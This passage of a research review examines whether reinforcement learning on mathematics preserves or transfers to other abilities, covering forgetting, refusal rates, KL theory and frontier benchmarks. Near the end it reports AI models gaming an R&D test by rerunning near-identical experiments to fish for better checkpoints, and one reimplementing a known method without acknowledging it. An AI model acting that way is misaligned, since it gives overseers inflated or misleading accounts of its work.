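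Researchers have also trained models directly on belief questions, but the results depend heavily on the quality of the questions. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on 3,200 questions. A model with 0.5 billion parameters improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on questions with four levels of nested belief, although it had practised only up to three. However, the smaller models' written reasoning shrank until it had little substance, and SFT on the answers alone did about as well. The reinforcement learning did not change scores on GSM8K's school mathematics, so unlike game play, this training did not transfer to mathematics.

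*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely explanation for such high scores. In HiToM, the answer is nearly always the object's location when the outermost character in the question leaves. This rule gets 95% of the questions right without tracking anyone else's beliefs. Four of the eight datasets the paper examined had serious shortcuts.

The results in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) fit this explanation. After training on HiToM questions with one to three levels, a 7B model scored 73.3% on the easiest of these and 94.2% on four-level questions, which it had not been trained on. Sarangi and Salam also trained models on other combinations of belief datasets and tested all seven models on OpenToM, a separate set of stories. The trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored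 59.2% when asked to reason step by step.

Zhong and colleagues got better results by training on datasets without obvious shortcuts. On OpenToM, their 7B model rose from 46.4% to 89.1% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning, compared with 83.1% after SFT and 78.7% after reinforcement learning without reasoning. The SFT examples contained only final answers, so SFT on good reasoning might have narrowed the gap. The models also generalized to unfamiliar kinds of belief questions. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve inference about beliefs when the questions require it. However, none of these experiments tested whether training a model on mathematics alone helps it understand people.

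### Refusals of harmful requests

Refusing a harmful request also depends on a model's inclination. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, SFT on mathematical solutions weakened that inclination, even though the training data contained no harmful material.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared this effect with that of RLVR in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematical problems and compared it with OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, two public models trained from the same starting point using SFT on reasoning. A separate model judged whether each response was harmful.

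| Test set (number of prompts) | Before training (% harmful) | GRPO (%) | OpenThinker, SFT (%) | s1.1, SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of harmful prompts (1,000) | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 50.3 |
| Hate speech (178) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 20.2 |
| Controversial topics (40) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| Physical safety (100) | 16.0 | 14.0 | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| Harmful questions (100) | 10.0 | 12.0 | 33.0 | 45.0 |

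The GRPO model stayed close to its starting point on the four smaller sets but got worse on the largest one. The rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large to be sampling noise. Both SFT models still did much worse than the GRPO model on that set, and s1.1 did worse on all five.

Cho and colleagues report that, across all their comparisons, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful responses by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while SFT raised it by 24.8. The RLVR average includes two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to 62.6% of the broad set before training. Training lowered this rate to 52.6% in one model and 38.0% in the other. The base model seldom refused, so it had few refusals to lose, and these decreases offset increases in other models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused much more often, and its rate on the broad set rose from 14.3% to 17.1% after GRPO.

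The methods weren't compared under matched conditions either. Other teams trained the SFT models with their own data and settings, and Cho and colleagues say their own RLVR maintained or modestly improved reasoning. A model that changes less in mathematics may also change less elsewhere. The results support the claim that RLVR can largely preserve refusals, but they don't show that the reward for correct answers protects them by itself.

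Cho and colleagues also argue theoretically that RLVR preserves refusals if success and safety are statistically independent. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of RLVR multiplies the original probability of each type of response by exp(g/β), where g is its chance of earning the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a refusal and a harmful answer have the same chance of earning a reward, both are multiplied by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change.

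This argument applies to an ideal model that can adjust its response to each prompt separately. In a real network, the same weights produce the answer to an algebra problem and the reply to a harmful request, so training on algebra can change how the model replies to harmful requests even if the training set contains none. The increase on the broad set after GRPO may be an example.

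## Theory and measurements inside the models

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually does little damage to a model's other abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the leading explanation in *RL's Razor*. They argue that a model can usually solve a new task in many ways, and that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the model's original behaviour, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pulls the model towards its training examples, however far they are from that behaviour.

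### The nearest model that is always right

They measure closeness with KL divergence. For a base model p and a new model q, each of which assigns a probability to every possible answer y, the divergence is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)).

KL(q‖p) is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as q puts probability on answers that were unlikely under p. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) are generally different.

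Let S be the set of correct answers and p(S) the base model's total probability of giving one. A new model that is always right puts all its probability inside S. There, p(y) equals p(S) times p(y|S), the probability that the base model gives y when it answers correctly. Substituting this into the definition gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(·|S)) − ln p(S).

The last term is the same for every model that always answers correctly. The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p(·|S). The always-correct model nearest to the base model therefore scales up the base model's probabilities for the correct answers until they add to one, keeping their ratios the same.

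Suppose the base model gives correct answer A with probability 0.15, correct answer B with probability 0.05 and wrong answers the rest of the time. A and B could be two valid solutions to the same problem.

| New model | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest model that is always right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Always gives A | 1 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Always gives B | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

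SFT produces the model in the last row if every training example happens to use B. All three models have perfect accuracy, but the last is almost twice as far from the base model as the first.

Sampling answers from the base model and keeping only the correct ones gives exactly the 0.75 and 0.25 in the first row. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this and refitting the model each time leads to the nearest always-correct model that the network can represent. The proof assumes that each fit is nearly exact and that the family of models has a convenient geometry, which neural networks generally lack.

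Ordinary training takes small steps, which need not preserve the three-to-one ratio. If a model has one adjustable score per answer, each step raises A's score by more than B's because the model writes A more often, so A's share grows past 75%. This narrowing would help explain why Yue and colleagues' trained models lost some rare solutions. But even a model that ends up writing only A is at 1.90 nats, far below 3.00. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect reinforcement learning to stay fairly near the base model, but weaker reason to expect it to reach the nearest point.

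### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained many copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool calls, using either GRPO or SFT with different settings. GRPO had no KL penalty, and SFT on mathematics used solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval, MMLU and HumanEval. The GRPO models improved on the new task with almost no loss on these benchmarks. The difference from SFT was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses.

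Hundreds of such runs would take a lot of compute, so they also built a smaller version of the experiment. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and, given a handwritten digit, to name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so the task has many perfect solutions. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured its accuracy on clothing. In one SFT dataset, they labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

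Forgetting in this miniature followed the same curve for every training method when plotted against KL divergence on the digit task. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation, compared with 71% for the language models. These figures are correlations, but the researchers also intervened by choosing SFT labels that stayed as close as possible to the original network, and SFT then forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results on both tasks, so at least in this setting, the output distribution reached by training mattered more than the algorithm.

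The theorem concerns KL(new‖base), but the best predictor of forgetting in the experiment was KL(base‖new), so the theorem does not establish the law. In the example above, KL(base‖new) is infinite for every model that is always right, because such a model gives zero probability to wrong answers that the base model often wrote. The difference may matter little in practice, since KL(new‖base) still explained 93% of the variation in the miniature.

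*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) avoids the infinity by considering models that still make mistakes. If training raises the success rate from z to α, the smallest possible KL(base‖new) is

z ln(z/α) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − α)).

A model reaches this minimum by keeping the original proportions among its right answers and among its wrong ones. Raising its success rate from 20% to 80% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.83 nats, and changing the proportions within either group adds to that. The paper uses this to argue that a model can forget more than necessary even when it learns from its own text, if the teacher scoring that text gives higher scores to different solutions. It assumes, but does not test, the link between KL and forgetting.

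Chen, Razin and colleagues at Princeton tested this independently in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, MMLU or the number game Countdown, and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. KL did separate RL from SFT. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on MMLU, GRPO produced a KL of 4.1 and lowered scores on other tasks by 0.3 points, while both kinds of SFT produced about ten times the KL and lowered those scores by around 30 points.

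But KL did not correctly rank the two kinds of SFT by how many points they lost. Training on a larger model's answers gave a KL of 48.4 and a loss of 28.9 points. Training on the model's own earlier answers gave a smaller KL, 39.3, and a larger loss, 34.6 points. Chen and colleagues estimated KL from 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on GSM8K's school mathematics under a wide range of settings, safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL from the starting model grew. This is the same correlation, found here with mathematical data. Larger models kept higher scores, but Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such benefit when they repeated SFT on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

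*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that GRPO's KL penalty prevents forgetting only if the old task's data are similar to the new task's, because the penalty measures KL only on the task being trained. The paper proves that KL measured on the *old* task limits how much reward the model can lose on it. For example, a model trained on algebra could write algebra much as before but write emails differently, and KL measured on algebra would not detect the change.

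### Training on the model's current text

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in several ways that might keep KL small. An earlier section proposed separating two of them by training a model on its own correct attempts and ignoring the failures. Shenfeld and colleagues did this with chemistry questions. They compared four methods:

- GRPO, which uses the model's own attempts and penalizes failures.
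- A simplified version that uses only the model's own correct attempts.
- Ordinary SFT, which uses correct answers from outside.
- SimPO, which uses right and wrong answers from outside and trains the model to prefer the right ones.

The two methods that used text generated by the current model preserved old abilities, while the two that used outside text did not. Penalizing failures had little effect on forgetting.

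The Princeton experiments, which include arithmetic, also had results consistent with this. They used a version of REINFORCE, an older algorithm, that weights each attempt by its raw reward of 1 or 0, so failures add nothing to the reward part of the update. The table shows results from training on Countdown, and the other tasks include MATH, instruction following, general knowledge and safety.

| Model and method | Gain on Countdown (points) | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
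|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, REINFORCE | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, REINFORCE | 11.9 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means a small improvement. REINFORCE preserved other abilities as well as GRPO did but learned far less. How GRPO compares attempts therefore seems to matter for learning, and the source of the text seems to matter for preserving other abilities. Removing GRPO's KL penalty changed little, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

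Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to each problem from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. The models still forgot a great deal. The simple theory does not easily explain this, because those answers come from exactly the distribution that it identifies as nearest to the base model. A likely explanation is that a handful of samples represents that distribution badly, and repeated training makes those particular answers far too probable. The large KL of 39.3 is consistent with this explanation.

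Generating new answers at the start of each pass prevented most of the forgetting, and the models still matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task. A developer may therefore get most of the protection without generating new answers for every update.

The Princeton group also offers a picture of why the source of the text matters, in which the model's outputs form two humps of probability, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT minimizes KL(target‖model), which heavily penalizes a model for missing outputs that are likely under the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model‖target), which penalizes a model for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target. In a simulation, the SFT objective drew probability away from the old hump to cover the new target, and the overlap with old knowledge fell by 0.12. The reinforcement learning objective moved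 the new-task hump to the target and left the old hump almost unchanged.

This picture depends on its assumptions. With a single hump, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT, losing 0.70 of the overlap compared with 0.64. With two humps, it also began to forget when the new target lay far from where the second hump started. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the harm to old behaviour becomes exponentially small when the old and new humps are well separated, but its reinforcement learning target includes the old behaviour by design, whereas a reward for correct mathematics alone does not. The paper also shows that SFT can keep the old hump if the developer mixes old examples into the data.

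### How many weights change

Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same under reinforcement learning and preference training, compared with only 6% to 15% under supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

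Almost every weight matrix contained changed weights, and the updates to each matrix were nearly full rank. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance, so the starting model partly determines which weights change.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time and freezing the rest. In a run with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, 90.5% of the second model's weights had the same values as the first's, and the second model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the first. Evidently, the frozen weights did not need to change for the model to learn the task. The experiment did not test whether freezing them protected anything else.

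The source of the training text also appears to affect how many weights change. SFT on a model's own correct solutions left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while a preference-training method on unfamiliar text left only 7.7% unchanged.

Reinforcement learning's weight updates appear sparse, meaning that many weights do not change, and much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a number format with few digits of precision. The next number above 0.5 that bfloat16 can represent is about 0.5039, so if training adds 0.001 to a weight of 0.5, the stored value rounds back to 0.5. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that nearly all the weights receive a training signal, but at reinforcement learning's usual low learning rates most of the changes are too small to survive rounding.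 When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse. Sparsity therefore cannot explain why a model keeps its other abilities.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticizes the fixed threshold that Mukherjee and colleagues used to decide whether a weight had changed, because bfloat16's precision varies with the size of the number. Its recount still found a large difference between reinforcement learning and distillation, with 79.9% of the weights unchanged in a Qwen3-8B model trained with GRPO on mathematics and 2.8% in a smaller Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The share was lower, at 36.3%, after a long run of reinforcement learning on mixed subjects.

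According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), *The Path Not Taken* attributes the pattern to small steps, the structure that pretraining gave the network, and rounding. There is less agreement on where the changes fall. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds most of them in the middle layers, for both reinforcement learning and SFT, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly across layers.

The size of the weight changes also predicts forgetting poorly. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small-scale experiment, three measures of how far the weights moved explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for KL divergence. The size of a weight change does not determine how much the model's outputs change.

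### Activations and tokens after mathematical training

Huan and colleagues first compared the activations of the three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base that they had trained on the same mathematical problems. Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes text. The researchers reduced them to the two directions of greatest variation and measured how far each copy's average position had moved from the base model's.

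| Training on mathematics | Shift on mathematics | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT, short solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

GRPO produced the smallest shift in each column, which Huan and colleagues take as a sign that it preserves the model's internal structure. The last column gives reason to doubt this, because the copy trained with SFT on long reasoning did far worse on the non-reasoning tests than the GRPO copy, even though the two had moved almost equally far. The long-reasoning SFT copy also did worse than the copy trained on short solutions, which had moved three times as far. This measure therefore did not capture whatever caused the lost points.

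Changes in the output probabilities are more informative. For the SFT copy trained on short solutions, KL from the base model was 0.372 on MATH-500 and 0.283 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. For the GRPO copy, it was 0.084 and 0.019. GRPO therefore changed the model less overall, and the change was more specific to mathematics. KL on IFEval was less than a quarter of KL on MATH-500 for GRPO, compared with about three quarters for SFT. Because IFEval was outside the training data, these figures partly answer the objection in *RL Forgets!*.

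Huan and colleagues also had each trained model write an answer and checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token. The average shift in rank was 0.98 places for GRPO and 10.6 for SFT on short solutions. In one example, where a user asks for a resignation email, the GRPO model's answer contained 14 tokens whose rank had shifted, and an SFT model's contained 158, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively". Such words may help with a hard equation but have no obvious use in this email. Part of the difference in counts is probably due to length, since a longer response has more tokens that can shift.

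Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar contrast between models with matched accuracy on the new task. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the internal representations of the model trained with reinforcement learning had a similarity of 0.94 to those of the original model, compared with 0.56 for the model trained with SFT. All these measurements are correlational and cannot show that the shift in representations caused the forgetting, because nobody varied the shift while holding the training fixed.

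*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for a more specific mechanism by comparing circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task. Its reinforcement learning model started from its SFT model rather than the base model, so the comparison concerns what reinforcement learning adds after SFT, not how the two methods differ when used separately.

### Habits that could carry over

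A small change explains why a model keeps its old abilities, but not why training on mathematics would improve its programming. A model that received no further training would have a KL of zero and keep all its abilities without improving any. In the Princeton experiments, GRPO raised Llama's Countdown score by 60.4 points but its average on the other tasks by only half a point, so preservation was nearly perfect with almost no positive transfer.

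A small KL divergence does not rule out transfer either. By the formula from *Denser ≠ Better*, raising a model's success rate on some other task from 40% to 60% requires only about 0.08 nats. Transfer depends on which behaviour changes and whether it is useful elsewhere.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four behaviors that might help a model improve its own reasoning. In one Countdown puzzle, for example, the player must make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4.

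- **Backward chaining** starts from the goal. Since 8 × 4 = 32, the other three numbers need to make 8.
- **Subgoal setting** breaks the work into parts, such as first making 5 from 30 − 25.
- **Verification** checks a result, here that (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 is indeed 32.
- **Backtracking** abandons a bad start, such as 30 + 3 = 33, when 25 and 4 cannot supply the missing 1.

After identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%, although both had started low. Before training, Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama. This is only a correlation, and the two models differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's habits directly.

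They fine-tuned Llama on a small set of worked puzzles that showed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen. Worked puzzles with wrong answers helped just as much if they showed the same habits. Filler of the same length as the reasoning did not help, and Llama's score stayed at 30% to 35%.

The last intervention comes closest to testing transfer. Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, rewritten as questions with reasoning and answers. One version of the text was rich in the four habits, and a control version had few of them. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number game, the model trained on the habit-rich text matched Qwen, while the control model improved little. Habits learned from general mathematical writing thus helped with the game. The study tested no other subject,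 so it does not show whether habits strengthened by the game would help with code.

Earlier results on that question conflict. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on Countdown solutions improved programming, while Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the game lowered the HumanEval score. Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest one reason narrow practice might transfer poorly. When Llama began with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Training on one kind of problem may suppress habits that another kind needs, and a long agentic task would probably need subgoals.

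If a base model already has such habits, reinforcement learning may mainly teach it when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to reproduce a trained model's performance without changing the base model's weights.

1. They grouped the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 categories, using patterns in its activations.
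2. For each category, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations.
3. They let the base model write solutions. Wherever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, they used the trained model's activations to pick a category and added the matching vector.

They applied the method to four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning, and four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On average across three sets of math problems, the steered base models recovered about 76% of the improvement from reinforcement learning but only 11% of the improvement from distillation. For the reinforcement learning models, the vectors acted on roughly 5% to 12% of tokens.

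Venhoff and colleagues' evidence comes from an intervention, and their controls support it. In the two models used for the controls, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing categories at random cut that to between 20% and 28%, and using random vectors made the base models worse than they were without steering.

The average of 76% somewhat overstates the result because the two smallest models raise it; they recovered more than 70% of the gain on every set of problems. For the 7B and 32B models, steering recovered about 90% of the gain on GSM8K's easier problems but only about half on the two sets of competition problems. The steered model also relies on the trained model throughout, and the researchers fitted the vectors to the trained model's choices. The unrecovered half of the gain on competition problems could include new skills, or habits that a few vectors describe badly.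 Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty about the distilled models, since low recovery might reflect a weakness of the method.

Venhoff and colleagues' account would explain how a small change in behaviour could lead to positive transfer. If mathematical training improves a model's sense of when to check a step, and the base model can already check both programs and calculations, a change to a few tokens could raise its coding score. Distillation would instead import methods from the teacher. But Venhoff and colleagues tested only mathematics, and their categories suit mathematics better than other subjects. Fitting the vectors on mathematical problems and applying them to LiveCodeBench would show whether the habits that improve a model's mathematics also explain its gains in code.

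## The record of released and frontier models

Most of the experiments so far used models with fewer than 40 billion parameters. Developers have published scores for much larger systems, and the models that are best at mathematics in 2026 are also among the best at repairing software and operating computers. The developers also trained these models on software and office work, so the scores are not clear evidence of large-scale transfer from mathematics.

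The question dates to 2024, when OpenAI's o1 did well at both contest mathematics and programming after training on a mixture that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI later described the systems behind its gold-medal-level results at the 2025 mathematics and informatics olympiads as general-purpose reasoning models rather than contest specialists. A general-purpose model has presumably practised both subjects, so its success in both is weak evidence that practice in one helped with the other.

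### DeepSeek's training problems

*DeepSeek-R1* is more useful because DeepSeek published its mixture of reinforcement learning problems. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the early version, by applying reinforcement learning on code as well as mathematics directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The table lists the problems DeepSeek collected for reinforcement learning.

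| Subject | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition problems with a checkable answer, no proofs |
| Code | 17,000, plus 8,000 bug repairs | Algorithm contests and bugs from real GitHub issues |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, nearly half of them in chemistry |
| Logic | 15,000 | Puzzles, brain teasers and predicting what programs do |
| General | 66,000 | Writing, editing, factual questions and role-play, used for R1 only |

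Mathematics made up less than a third of the reasoning problems. Several of the others closely resemble benchmarks that researchers use to measure transfer. The logic set included Zebra puzzles and the card game 24, and each bug-repair problem came with tests that the fix had to pass, much as in SWE-bench. High scores on such benchmarks therefore result from direct training.

DeepSeek built the final R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long solutions, applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, fine-tuned again on a mixture of reasoning and other text, and finished with reinforcement learning on all types of task. In the table, CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high-school students, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several languages, and ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to varied user requests.

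| Test | R1-Zero | First fine-tuning | Reasoning RL | Second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (%) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
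| IFEval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The reasoning stage raised AIME by 15 points and SWE-bench Verified by 5, and barely changed IFEval. The smaller experiments showed roughly the same pattern, with clear gains on reasoning and little change in instruction following. Aider-Polyglot rose by 19 points in the reasoning stage and by another 19 in the second fine-tuning. DeepSeek attributes the second gain partly to added code-engineering data.

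R1-Zero beat the final R1 model on CNMO and GPQA but scored far lower on IFEval, which tests instruction following. This makes R1-Zero look partly narrow, but the low score doesn't necessarily mean that reinforcement learning damaged its ability to follow instructions. DeepSeek started from a base model that had never had instruction training, and the comparison doesn't include an IFEval score for that base model, so it doesn't show whether the score fell.

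DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 did not improve hugely on DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model, at software engineering. The company says it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because their tests take a long time to run. R1 also could not use search engines or calculators. If a large gain in mathematics were enough to produce a good software agent, R1 should have done better. A smaller benefit is still possible, since other parts of the training could have masked it.

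### What general training did to Qwen3

Alibaba's Qwen3 models went through a similar sequence. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it began with fine-tuning on long chains of thought and reinforcement learning on reasoning. A stage called thinking mode fusion then taught the model to work both with and without long reasoning, and a stage of general reinforcement learning followed. (The smaller Qwen3 models learned from the larger ones by distillation.)

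The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found that general reinforcement learning improved instruction following and agent skills, but that the model's scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench with long reasoning fell over the last two training stages. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skill at hard problems, and it accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

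DeepSeek-R1's AIME score rose slightly in its last training stage, from 78.1% to 79.8%. DeepSeek kept rewarding mathematics during that stage and added general data only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. Whether general training lowers a model's mathematics performance may depend on how much mathematics stays in the training mixture.

Contest mathematics and agent skill moved in opposite directions during Qwen3's training. The two abilities may share a great deal, but developers can evidently improve one while somewhat weakening the other. The Qwen team also planned to put more computing power into reinforcement learning for agents that learn from their environment, which suggests that it did not expect further reasoning training to produce such agents.

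### Mathematics at the frontier in 2026

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematical problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 38% on the original Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that AI had by then solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated.

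OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, so access seems unlikely to explain that earlier record.

Other tests still separate the models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave five models a budget of $300 per problem to settle 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had expert reviewers grade solutions to ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven at a total cost of $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that an academic team built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888.

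ProofCouncil's result is hard to attribute to mathematical or agentic ability alone. Its base model was Astra, so the two extra solutions came from how the harness organized the work and how much computation it used. The reviewers judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. An agent that can search the literature and check its own drafts has an advantage in research mathematics that it would not have in a contest.

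### Mathematical and agentic scores side by side

OpenAI's announcement of Astra includes scores for rival models, so readers can compare results in mathematics with results in agentic work. Terminal-Bench tests command-line tasks, AutomationBench tests professional work, and DeepSWE tests software engineering.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised (%) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (%) | AutomationBench (%) | DeepSWE 1.1 (%) |
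|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 37.3 | 18.1 | 72.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2 | 52.6 | 26.9 | 73.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8 | 44.5 | 17.4 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 55.8 | 31.4 | 67.4 |

Astra beat Sol on all four tests, as one would expect if being better at mathematics made a model a better agent. But OpenAI also credits targeted training for professional environments, which would directly explain the AutomationBench gain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was almost ten points behind Sol in mathematics but ahead of it on the other three.

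The two Fable models are the most informative pair. Fable 5.1 scored the same as Fable 5 in mathematics, 11 points higher on Terminal-Bench and 14 points higher on AutomationBench. Anthropic's changes improved agentic work without a measurable gain in mathematics. The mathematics test may have missed a small gain, since the original Tier 4 had only 48 problems and each counted for about two points. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any reasoning setting, so scores in the same row may come from different settings.

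Epoch AI's combined scores are consistent with this pattern. Its Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Lee computed separate indices for mathematics and software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. On the overall index, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164.

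### Open-ended research

If mathematical skill transferred very broadly, it should help with AI research, which involves mathematics, programming and long chains of decisions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this by asking models to invent a training method. They used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) as a comparison, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes.

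GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, or 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

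GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later and were probably trained on the SDPO paper, so Owen and Bye could not use them to test invention. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, which suggests that implementing an idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one.

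In two case studies, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* had agents spend six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the outcome. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the article similarly concludes that they cannot yet do open-ended research.

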